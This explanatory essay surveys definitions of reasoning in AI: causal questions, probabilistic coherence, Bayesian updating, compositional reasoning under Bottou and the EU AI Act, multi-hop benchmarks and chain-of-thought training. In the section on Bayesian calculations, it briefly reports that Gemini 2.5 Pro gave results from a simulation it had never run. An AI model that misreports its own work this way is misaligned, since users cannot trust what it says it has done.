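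Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Association concerns what seeing one thing indicates about another, and intervention concerns what would happen if someone changed something. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a colleague who brought an umbrella on a rainy Tuesday would have brought it if that day had been dry.

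*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines such questions with a structural causal model, which computes each variable from its parents and a random "noise" term. The noise is the same for the actual and the imagined Tuesday. Suppose the colleague takes an umbrella regardless of the weather on 10% of days, never takes one on another 10%, and follows the weather on the remaining 80%. This produces the same 0.9 and 0.1 as before, and the answer to the question about Tuesday is 10/90, or about 0.11. Suppose instead that the colleague follows the weather on 90% of days and does the opposite on the other 10%. This also produces 0.9 and 0.1 and predicts the same effect for any ban, but the answer is 0. So even complete knowledge of observations and interventions can fail to determine the answer to a counterfactual question.

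Researchers disagree about whether causal reasoning needs anything beyond probability. Pearl says nobody can answer causal questions "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary", while the statistician Andrew Gelman finds it baffling that Pearl wraps statistical problems in causal structure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the do-operator is a convenient shorthand, because a modeller can write one joint distribution that covers both the observed world and the world after the intervention, then use ordinary probability to answer causal questions.

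In the paper's aspirin example, people with worse headaches take more of the drug, so higher doses can go with longer headaches even when aspirin shortens them. In the second world of the model, the dose no longer depends on how bad the headache is, but headaches respond to aspirin as before. The model then correctly predicts that assigning a higher dose shortens the headache. The mathematics seems right, but the assumption that headaches respond as before is itself causal, and the survey data can't supply it. In either notation, a causal reasoner needs information beyond the probabilities of what it has observed.

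### How probability compares with logic

Deduction in propositional logic is a special case of probabilistic inference. If P(heavy) = 1 and P(insured | heavy) = 1, the rules of probability give P(insured) = 1. The physicist Richard Cox argued in 1946 that numerical degrees of belief must obey these rules if they meet a few consistency conditions. E. T. Jaynes built on this in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), which treats probability as an extension of logic to uncertain statements.

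Probability also handles the parcel of cash that was a problem for classical logic. A clerk can hold that P(insured | heavy) is 0.98 and that P(insured | heavy and contains cash) is 0. Learning about the cash lowers the clerk's belief that the parcel is insured without creating a contradiction.

Probability is weaker in other ways. A Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, so it can't express a rule about every parcel. It needs separate variables for Ana's parcel, Ben's and all the others. Researchers have combined probability with quantifiers, but the resulting systems are much harder to compute with. Even without quantifiers, exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, as Gregory Cooper proved in 1990, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them. Practical systems therefore often approximate, for instance by drawing random samples.

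Yann LeCun proposed a looser framework in 2022, in which an energy function assigns low numbers to combinations that fit together well. Inference is the search for the answer with the lowest energy. If the energy is the negative logarithm of a probability, the search finds the most probable answer, but energies don't have to correspond to probabilities.

### Coherence and Dutch books

The probabilistic definition requires coherence, meaning that a system's degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. It doesn't require explicit symbols or certain conclusions. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.5, and will pay those prices for tickets that each return 1 if the event happens. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for 1.1 and pay out exactly 1, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti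 proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

A system's probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Coherence also does not show how a system got its numbers, since a lookup table of well-chosen probabilities would pass a coherence test. Incoherence is more informative, because it rules out the possibility that the system calculated all its answers correctly from one set of beliefs.

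### Do language models give coherent probabilities?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' probability judgments add up to zero in combinations where probability theory requires it, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). The sums of GPT-4's judgments differed systematically from zero, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the pattern resembled human errors.

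Newer models do better. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 the same 78 questions that 553 Americans had answered before the 2020 presidential election, about the chances of Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning various states. People rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible, in 58.5% of the relevant judgments, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. The probability that Trump would win a state and the probability that Biden would win it should add up to 1. People's estimates missed that total by 0.25 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.00004.

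The design probably helped GPT-5 with the sums. It could see its last seven questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so its figure for Trump in Ohio was still visible when it gave one for Biden, or the other way round. Andrews and Sarkar removed this help by asking each question in a new session. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a share and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. Four basic ranges and their combinations gave 14 events per share. Their measure of incoherence is the profit a bookmaker could guarantee per unit staked:

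profit = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined. Betting a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third of a unit against the combined range earns about 0.011 in every outcome.

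The average profit ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so randomness explains little of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks increased incoherence. Profits rose when the prompt mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and rose most when it included optimism about the share or an uninformed guess of 70%. The incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one query.

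In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found the same contrast with questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers were incoherent for almost every model and rule they tested. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

How much this incoherence matters depends on whether the reasoner is a single conversation or the model as a whole. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that asking in separate conversations doesn't excuse it, because a bookmaker could place the bets in separate conversations too. Filbry and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of a lasting shared representation, not to an inability to apply the rules. Both points can be right. The results suggest that these models can build a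 coherent set of probabilities when the related events appear together in a conversation, but do not reliably hold one beforehand. The definition requires a system to compute from probabilities it already holds, so a single conversation may meet it when the model as a whole does not.

### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their stored values. Researchers call this in-context learning, and one account treats it as Bayesian inference. *Everything Is Prediction* describes the training text as a mixture of hidden "concepts" z, such as "translate this into French". The model's prediction is then an average over concepts:

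P(next token | prompt) = Σ over z of P(next token | z) × P(z | prompt)

Each example in the prompt shifts the posterior P(z | prompt) towards the concepts that fit that example. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains why training might produce this behaviour. The predictor with the lowest average error across a mixture of tasks is by definition Bayes-optimal, so training that reduces this error should bring a network closer to that predictor.

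Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this account called the martingale property, which is that imagining data shouldn't change a prediction on average, because imagined data contains no new information. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees three heads and one tail. Its probability of heads is now 4/6. If it imagines a head, which it does with probability 4/6, this rises to 5/7, and if it imagines a tail, it falls to 4/7. The average is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 4/6, the same as before.

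Falck and colleagues gave a series of 50 coin flips to models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked them to continue it. When the models added 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they added 100, deviations were more common. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even over a short run. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. They acknowledged that a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long run, so the short-run failures are the stronger evidence.

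Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also used coin flips but reached a more favourable conclusion. The models they tested started with poor priors about the coin but updated them in a broadly Bayesian way. The two results are compatible, since a model could update roughly correctly on real flips and still drift when it generates its own.

A model may also apply Bayes' rule with a prior suited to predicting text rather than to the task. *Embers of autoregression* applies Bayes' rule to a model's choice of output, which depends on P(input | output) × P(output). When a model decodes a simple cipher, only one output fits the input, so it shouldn't matter how common that output is in ordinary text. In practice it does matter, because the model's likelihoods are imperfect, and the prior can then lead the model to a wrong answer.

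### Training models to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models by having them recommend flights to simulated customers over five rounds. In each round, the model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred. Each customer had one of 624 possible sets of preferences, such as for short or cheap flights, which the model was not told. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Three small open models scored 36–37% after one round and 37–38% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. People improved from 39% to 47%.

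The researchers then trained the three models on one of two sets of example conversations. In one set the assistant always picked the right flight, and in the other it made the same picks as the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. The models trained on right answers reached 53–62%, while those that imitated the Bayesian program reached 68–76%. They also improved at recommending hotels and choosing products from a shopping site, which they hadn't been trained to do. This suggests that they learned something about updating beliefs, and not just which flights to pick.

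Good imitation alone is weak evidence of reasoning, though. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), one teacher was an ordinary language model that succeeded only 0.2% of the time on one task. The students that imitated it had the lowest prediction error because it was the most predictable teacher.

Recent models can do some Bayesian calculations without special training. Filbry and colleagues invented eight classes of protein and six experiments, gave the models every probability they needed, and compared their answers with the exact posterior. When the models had to answer immediately, they did badly, and by the end they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than the exact method did. When they could write a chain of thought first, their answers were nearly exact, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. That fits a theory that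 written steps help by linking probabilities a model has learned separately, though here the prompt supplied the probabilities.

In a harder version, no formula gave the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but reported results from one it had not run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the reference method. The model and the code interpreter together therefore met the probabilistic definition on this task, although the model alone had not.

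### Tests of causal reasoning

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is among the most widely used tests of formal causal reasoning. Its generator creates a causal model, turns it into a yes-or-no question in English, and computes the right answer. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. As *CRAwDAD* (2025) explains, some contradict everyday knowledge and others use made-up variables, so that models can't answer by repeating familiar facts about causes.

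*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) tested five models on CLadder's questions about interventions and reported "Rung Collapse", the use of association to answer a question about intervention. Rates ranged from 31.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 47.6% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude's two reported figures, 31.1% and 68.9%, add to 100%, so the rate apparently counts every wrong answer, whatever caused it. The paper describes CLadder as free of associational shortcuts.

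*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found many shortcuts in CLadder's questions. Some questions give the probability of X without Y and then with Y, and ask whether doing Y would make X more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. In the umbrella example, the same shortcut would imply that handing out umbrellas causes rain. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 87% using superficial features of the questions.

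Leading reasoning models now regularly exceed 90% on CLadder, so Clarke and colleagues removed information from its questions to see what these scores depend on. Deleting the background and the causal structure lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

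The researchers think the models probably saw CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns. On CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactuals, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing. But the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the two tests must share some superficial patterns, which the leading models don't seem to use. The experiments give good reason to distrust high scores on CLadder, but they don't establish what the models do instead.

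Other tests use Pearl's terms more loosely. *METER* (2026) has an intervention level in which a model reads a medical text and predicts that a procedure will clear a blocked artery and restore blood flow. A survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), notes that such tests don't use "intervention" in its classical sense of changing the process that generates the data. A model could succeed by following a causal chain stated in the text, without having to distinguish observing a variable from changing it.

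*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder's questions supply everything needed for the calculation, so they don't test whether a model can tell when the evidence is too weak for any causal conclusion. *CausalT5k* (2026) addresses this with matched pairs of causal claims, one from a valid study design and one with a flaw that makes it invalid. It scores the acceptance of valid claims separately from the rejection of invalid ones, so a model that rejected every claim would get full marks for rejection but none for acceptance.

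## Reasoning as the recombination of earlier knowledge

*From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (Bottou, 2011; revised journal version 2013) defined reasoning as "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". This definition is broader than those based on logic or probability alone. It covers the operations each uses to get from what a system knows to an answer, along with much simpler ones.

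In mathematics, an algebra is a set of objects with operations that combine them into new objects, as addition combines two numbers into a third. Bottou's objects are pieces of knowledge, which can be stated facts, probabilities or trained neural networks. The system also needs rules for what each combination means.

Suppose the courier's computer has stored that Ana's parcel is at the Leeds depot and that Omar manages the Leeds depot. Neither fact alone is enough to answer "Who manages the depot where Ana's parcel is?", but the computer can answer it by looking up the depot and then its manager. This is composition, which means combining pieces of stored knowledge or trained modules by a rule to answer a question that none of them is enough to answer alone.

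Composition lets a computer answer many more questions than it has stored facts. If each of 50 relations (such as "manager of") links each of 1,000 entities to one other entity, the computer has to store 50,000 facts. A two-step question consists of a starting entity, a first relation and a second relation, so the same facts answer up to 1,000 × 50 × 50 = 2.5 million two-step questions. The lookup program would need a separate row for each question.

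### A face recogniser built from parts

Bottou's main example is a program that names the people in photographs. Training it directly requires someone to label a great many photographs with names. Examples are easier to collect for a simpler task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, because two faces in one picture usually belong to different people and two faces in successive frames of a video usually belong to the same person.

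The design has three trainable modules. The preprocessor P turns a photograph into a short list of numbers that represents the face. The comparator D takes two such lists and decides whether they match, and the classifier C takes one list and gives a name. For photographs x and y, the engineers build two programs:

same person(x, y) = D(P(x), P(y))

name(x) = C(P(x))

They train the first program on the plentiful pairs. Then they take P out, attach it to C, and train the second program on a small set of named photographs. The small set is enough because P has already learned which features distinguish one face from another, which leaves C much less to learn. Bottou compares P's output to the abstractions in ordinary reasoning, concepts that nobody observes directly but that help with many problems.

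### Matching models to questions

Bottou calls the general form of this a "reasoning system". It consists of a space of models and a set of composition rules, which must make the structure of the models match the structure of the questions. The mathematical term for such a match is a homomorphism. If m(q) is the model that answers question q, then

m(q₁ ∘ q₂) = m(q₁) • m(q₂)

where ∘ combines two questions and • combines two models. In the depot example, q₂ is "Which depot holds this parcel?" and q₁ is "Who manages this depot?". Anyone who can split the long question into these two therefore knows which lookups to chain together.

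Logical and probabilistic reasoning are special cases of this definition. In first-order logic, the models determine when a formula is true, and the rules of inference connect the models for different formulas. Logic can express most of mathematics, but finding an answer often requires searching a vast number of combinations. In probabilistic reasoning, the models are conditional probabilities, and knowing some of them fixes or limits others. Bottou considers probabilistic reasoning more practical but less expressive, since logic can describe probability theory but not the reverse.

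Causal reasoning adds Pearl's do-operator to probability to represent the effects of interventions, which correlations alone don't show. Bottou also notes that banning umbrellas will not stop the rain, even though the two are correlated. Spatial reasoning, such as working out how a room would look from the doorway, follows the rules of geometry and doesn't need all of logic. Newton's mechanics also counts as reasoning, because we can measure the relative masses of two objects with scales and then use Newton's laws to predict what happens when the objects collide.

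Bottou doubted that a single reasoning system could be both more powerful than all the others and fast enough to use. People understand a scene or a sentence at once, with no sign that they analyse it formally, so he suspected that a middle layer of reasoning has a simpler algebra than that of logic.

For language, Bottou proposed building this layer from two trainable modules. The association module takes two vectors (lists of numbers), each representing a word or phrase, and combines them into one vector that represents both. The output has the same form as the inputs, so the module can combine it with another word and repeat this to any depth. The dissociation module recovers the two parts from the combined vector. Together, the modules can store a sentence's entire structure in a vector of fixed length, but a long enough sentence will lose some detail because the vector can hold only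 a limited amount.

### What the definition excludes

Bottou's list of reasoning systems also includes astrology, which interprets social events by reasoning about the motion of planets. Bottou calls it non-falsifiable and unlikely to predict anything useful, but it qualifies because the definition doesn't require right answers. This breadth is defensible because people do reason badly, and a definition limited to good reasoning would exclude those cases.

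A text scanner is a harder case. Engineers train one module to cut an image into characters, another to recognise single characters, and a third to score how likely a sequence of characters is. Joined together, the three modules can read a page, and Bottou counts this as a simple form of reasoning. He argues that, in the history of mathematics, algebraic structures have mattered more than the objects they operate on. That is a good reason to study logic and joined modules within one theory, but it doesn't show that the theory matches what people mean by reasoning.

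The definition excludes the parcel lookup program, which only returns answers it already has. It probably also excludes the shortcut program, because that is a single module trained on one kind of question. But if the firm gave the shortcut program a second module that reads weights from photographs of labels, the two modules together could answer questions that neither could answer alone. The combined program would then meet the definition, even though it would still print "insured" after the firm reversed its rule.

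The definition also leaves open who does the combining. Engineers decided how to assemble the face recogniser, so one could say that they did the reasoning and the program only carries out the result. Another of Bottou's examples is a handwriting reader in which an algorithm assembles a new model for each image. A stricter version of the definition would count only systems that, like this one, choose the combination themselves.

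### The legal meaning of "infer"

The European Union had to draw a similar line in its AI Act, which applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat this ability as indispensable. They say their reading is consistent with an international standard that defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises".

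The legal term is broader than the standard's, because it also covers how developers build a system. The two kinds of technique that count as enabling inference are machine learning and drawing conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded, as early programs for medical diagnosis did. The guidelines exclude software that only follows rules written by people, such as a database that finds every customer who bought a certain product. They also exclude traditional chess programs and programs that always predict the average.

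These categories overlap. The guidelines say that expert systems can "reason" by sorting, searching, matching and chaining, yet they exclude databases that sort and filter. The Logic Theorist was a deductive program guided by hand-written heuristics, so it fits both a description of what the guidelines include and a description of what they exclude. Bottou's definition is clearer about databases. Under that definition, a database that combines a table of parcels with a table of depots to answer a new question is reasoning, because it recombines knowledge.

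*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) sorts systems that learn from data by how much the data shape them.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression |
| 2 | A choice among fixed alternatives | Automatic selection of variables |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision trees |
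| 4 | The features that the rule uses | Neural networks, including language models |

Levels 3 and 4 fit the Act's idea of deriving a model from data, but the status of level 1 is unclear. The guidelines say that methods such as logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for estimating probabilities, "have the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing. This conflicts with the Act, which says that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing.

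Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 records. In the first, an algorithm chose the variables and grouped their values, which puts it at level 3. In the second, people made those choices and the data were used only to fit the coefficients of a logistic regression, which puts it at level 1. The first scored 0.852 and the second 0.850 on a common measure of how well a score separates people who default from people who don't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two programs that perform almost identically can therefore differ in whether they legally count as inferring.

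An amending regulation from the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament left the definition of an AI system unchanged, though it postponed the main duties for uses such as credit scoring to December 2027. Under that definition, the courier's shortcut program would count as inferring if it were a neural network, while the rule program might not. The logical definition instead ranks the rule program above the shortcut program.

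### Operations over variables

Some cognitive scientists use "algebraic" in a stricter sense than Bottou. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the classic argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that mental abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who can think that Ana owes Ben money can also think that Ben owes Ana money. They called this systematicity and argued that it arises because thoughts, like sentences, have parts that the mind can rearrange.

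The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists two requirements for such a system. It needs a combinatorial syntax, in which rules build complex symbols out of simpler ones, and a compositional semantics, in which what a complex symbol stands for depends on its parts and their arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that neural networks, as models of the mind, lack this structure. They accepted that a network might *implement* a system that has it, as electronic circuits implement a computer program.

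Gary Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) specifies the requirement as operations over variables. The operation "copy x" works for every x, including one that was not in the system's training data. Marcus trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When the network then received an odd number, it still gave a final digit of 0, because it had learned to copy the examples but had not learned the general operation.

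Bottou's definition requires a system to combine its parts by rule, and Marcus's also requires each operation to work on anything a variable can stand for. The face recogniser fits Bottou's definition because its engineers can attach P to any module that accepts P's output. Marcus's definition would also require P to work on faces unlike those in its training data, and nothing ensures that it does.

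### Neural modules, cascades and tools

Several later systems fit Bottou's definition closely. In neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, the wording of a question about an image determines how the system combines its modules. For "What colour is the bird?", the system joins a module that finds birds to a module that describes colours. It can reuse the bird-finding module for "Where is the bird?". The system builds the combination itself, so it meets the stricter version of the definition.

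With language models, the modules can be calls to a single model with different prompts. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, describe such arrangements as probabilistic programs whose variables are pieces of text. In the simplest cascade, the model writes a "thought" and then an answer:

P(answer | question) = Σ over thoughts of P(answer | question, thought) × P(thought | question)

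The composition rules are therefore those of probability theory. Adding up every possible thought is infeasible, so in practice the program samples one or a few. Other cascades have more parts. In selection-inference, the model picks out relevant facts, draws a new conclusion from them, and repeats both steps as needed. Another cascade adds a verifier, a model that judges whether each step is valid, which matters because errors add up over a long chain of modules.

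Dohan and colleagues also had a language model play both sides of Twenty Questions, with one side guessing a concept that only the other had seen. The model solved 29% of the tasks, which they present as a preliminary result. The experiment mainly shows that the framework can describe an exchange between two modules.

In most cascades a programmer decides the order of the steps. Current language models can also call tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's text. The model's output determines which tool is used and when, so the model does the combining. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this when it wrote and ran a simulation to solve the probability problem it had failed without a code interpreter.

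### Tests with invented commands

A test of composition has to distinguish knowing the parts from being able to combine them. SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed in 2018, pairs simple commands with actions, so that "walk twice" means WALK WALK. In one version, a network sees "jump" only on its own during training but sees other verbs in many combinations, and then has to carry out commands such as "jump twice". The networks that Lake and Baroni tested got about 1% of these commands right, although they did well on new commands that resembled the training examples.

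In 2023, Lake and Baroni showed that a different kind of training largely solves this problem. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of the words changed from task to task. Memorising word meanings was useless, so the network had to learn to work them out from a few examples and combine them. It then made mistakes on fewer than 1% of SCAN commands with a newly learned word, but it failed on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training.

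The result shows that an ordinary neural network can behave systematically, but it doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument was about *why* minds are systematic. In a system that rearranges symbols, systematicity follows from the design, whereas Lake and Baroni's network acquired it through training that rewarded systematic behavior.

### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

For language models, the usual test is a question that requires two facts, such as "In what year was the author of this book born?" Researchers call each step a hop. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often answered both hops correctly when asked separately but still got the combined question wrong. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, out of those where it gets each hop right separately.

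Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models, using tasks that ranged from finding an author's birth year to adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Among Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters (the model's adjustable values) to 39% at 405 billion, but there was no improvement beyond 70 billion. Models that could write out intermediate steps did better. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation. The models had to work out each task from ten examples, so some failures may come from misreading the task.

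A right answer can also mislead, because a model may reach it without combining the facts the question calls for. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it gives the right country without using her birth year. They therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

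Another way to rule out such shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. When the models had to answer without writing any steps, they failed to combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. So they had some ability to combine facts, but it depended on how they had learned them.

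Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause by training small transformers from scratch. Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, pass text through a stack of layers. The models learned a large set of single facts and practised two-hop questions built from some of them. They could then answer new two-hop questions whenever they had practised combining the *second* fact, even if they had not practised combining the first. If they had learned the second fact only on its own, they did no better than chance.

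Zhang and colleagues trace this to the upper layers, which had not learned to use the result of the first hop as an input for the second. Bottou's association module avoids this problem because its output has the same form as its inputs. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, a "looped" model, works on the same principle. It sends its results through the same layers a second time, and it answered all the kinds of two-hop question in the test.

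Looping alone does not always enable a transformer to combine facts it has learned. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard transformer and two looped ones answered almost none of the questions whose linking entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A new looped design answered nearly all of them, but only when it was trained to predict just the answers. When it was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined.

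More steps also require far more training. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models to answer questions of two, three and four hops without writing out the steps. The data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Ordinary training text may teach this skill slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a two-hop question about birth years with all the facts in the prompt. The best model scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of other text.

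### Recent models without written steps

The largest commercial models now do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions that combine real but unrelated facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. Without writing any steps, GPT-4, from 2023, got 10% of two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, although Greenblatt could not completely rule out that it was reasoning in hidden steps. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

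Greenblatt also separated chaining from recall by giving Claude Opus 4.5 tables containing all the facts it needed. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of those with four hops. From memory, it had done worse than its predecessor Opus 4, which got 31% of the two-hop questions right. So a model that scores low on questions about remembered facts may be able to follow a chain but unable to retrieve the second fact using an answer it has worked out but not written down.

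GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts, which both models had to answer immediately. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question describes the city less directly than the last.

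| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

The comparison is informal, with 20 or 50 attempts at each question, and Astra may not have worked through every step. Still, Subramani had just made up many of the questions, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Subramani suspects that Astra's looped design helps by giving the model more than one chance to retrieve a fact. Astra has almost certainly learned where Einstein was born, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 20% in the last row, where it had to use that fact as well. The limit therefore seems to be how many steps the model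 can take before it has to answer, more than which facts it has learned.

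## Reasoning as written intermediate steps

Under one working definition, a system reasons if it produces intermediate steps before its answer. Language models that do this are called "reasoning models". Writing the steps lets a model use the result of one in the next, whereas a model that must answer at once has to finish all its work before the first token of the answer. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* gives a fuller definition of reasoning in language models, as the capacity to "generate and verify intermediate representations" that connect a prompt to an answer.

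None of the three parcel programs meets the definition, because each prints only "insured". Even the lookup program would meet the short version if it printed a stored derivation before its answer, just as it would satisfy the formula for deduction. Whether the definition describes more than an output format depends on how, if at all, the steps contribute to the answer.

The practice began with the worked examples that Wei and colleagues put in their prompts. Other researchers soon found that asking the model to think step by step often helped too. OpenAI's o1 wrote out its steps without being asked, though users saw only a summary of them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with its full chains of thought and an account of its training, which let outside researchers study what the written steps do.

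### Training on checked answers

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use R1 to illustrate how developers train a reasoning model. The model writes several responses to a question whose answer a program can check. Each response has a chain of thought (or trace) and an answer, and the program checks only the answer. Training then makes the responses with right answers more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeats with new questions.

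Suppose a model is asked how many bottles are in 17 crates of 24. One response reads "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 408". Another reads "17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, so 408". When only the final answer is graded, both earn the full reward, although the second contains two errors that cancel out. Some developers have trained separate models to grade each step, but Kambhampati and colleagues report that this approach has become less popular since R1.

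The sum that Dohan and colleagues used for the simplest of their cascades also describes this process. With x for the question, z for the trace and y for the answer,

P(y | x) = Σ over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

Suppose a model uses a sound method for the crates problem 60% of the time and gets the right answer in 95% of those cases. Otherwise it makes a rough guess, which is right 10% of the time. Its chance of a right answer is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. If training raises the share of traces that use the sound method to 90%, the chance rises to 0.865, even though the model is no better at carrying out either method.

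*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) trains models to maximise the logarithm of this sum directly. For each training question, the method starts from a trace written by a version of the model that may have the correct answer in its prompt. Such a trace may be closer to a justification of the answer than to a record of how the model found it. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) explains that going through z is worthwhile when P(y | x) is harder to model than P(z | x) and P(y | x, z), because it replaces a hard inference with a chain of easier ones.

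The formula does not require z to be a good argument, or even readable. A row of dots would qualify if it made the right answer more likely. The formula also has no term for the "verify" in the survey's definition.

### Chaining facts learned apart

A model learns nothing new about the world while it writes intermediate steps, so it isn't obvious why writing them should help. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit to the structure of the training data. Texts tend to cover a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital but rarely describes its climate, which is covered on the page about Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital therefore does better if it first writes "the capital of France is Paris".

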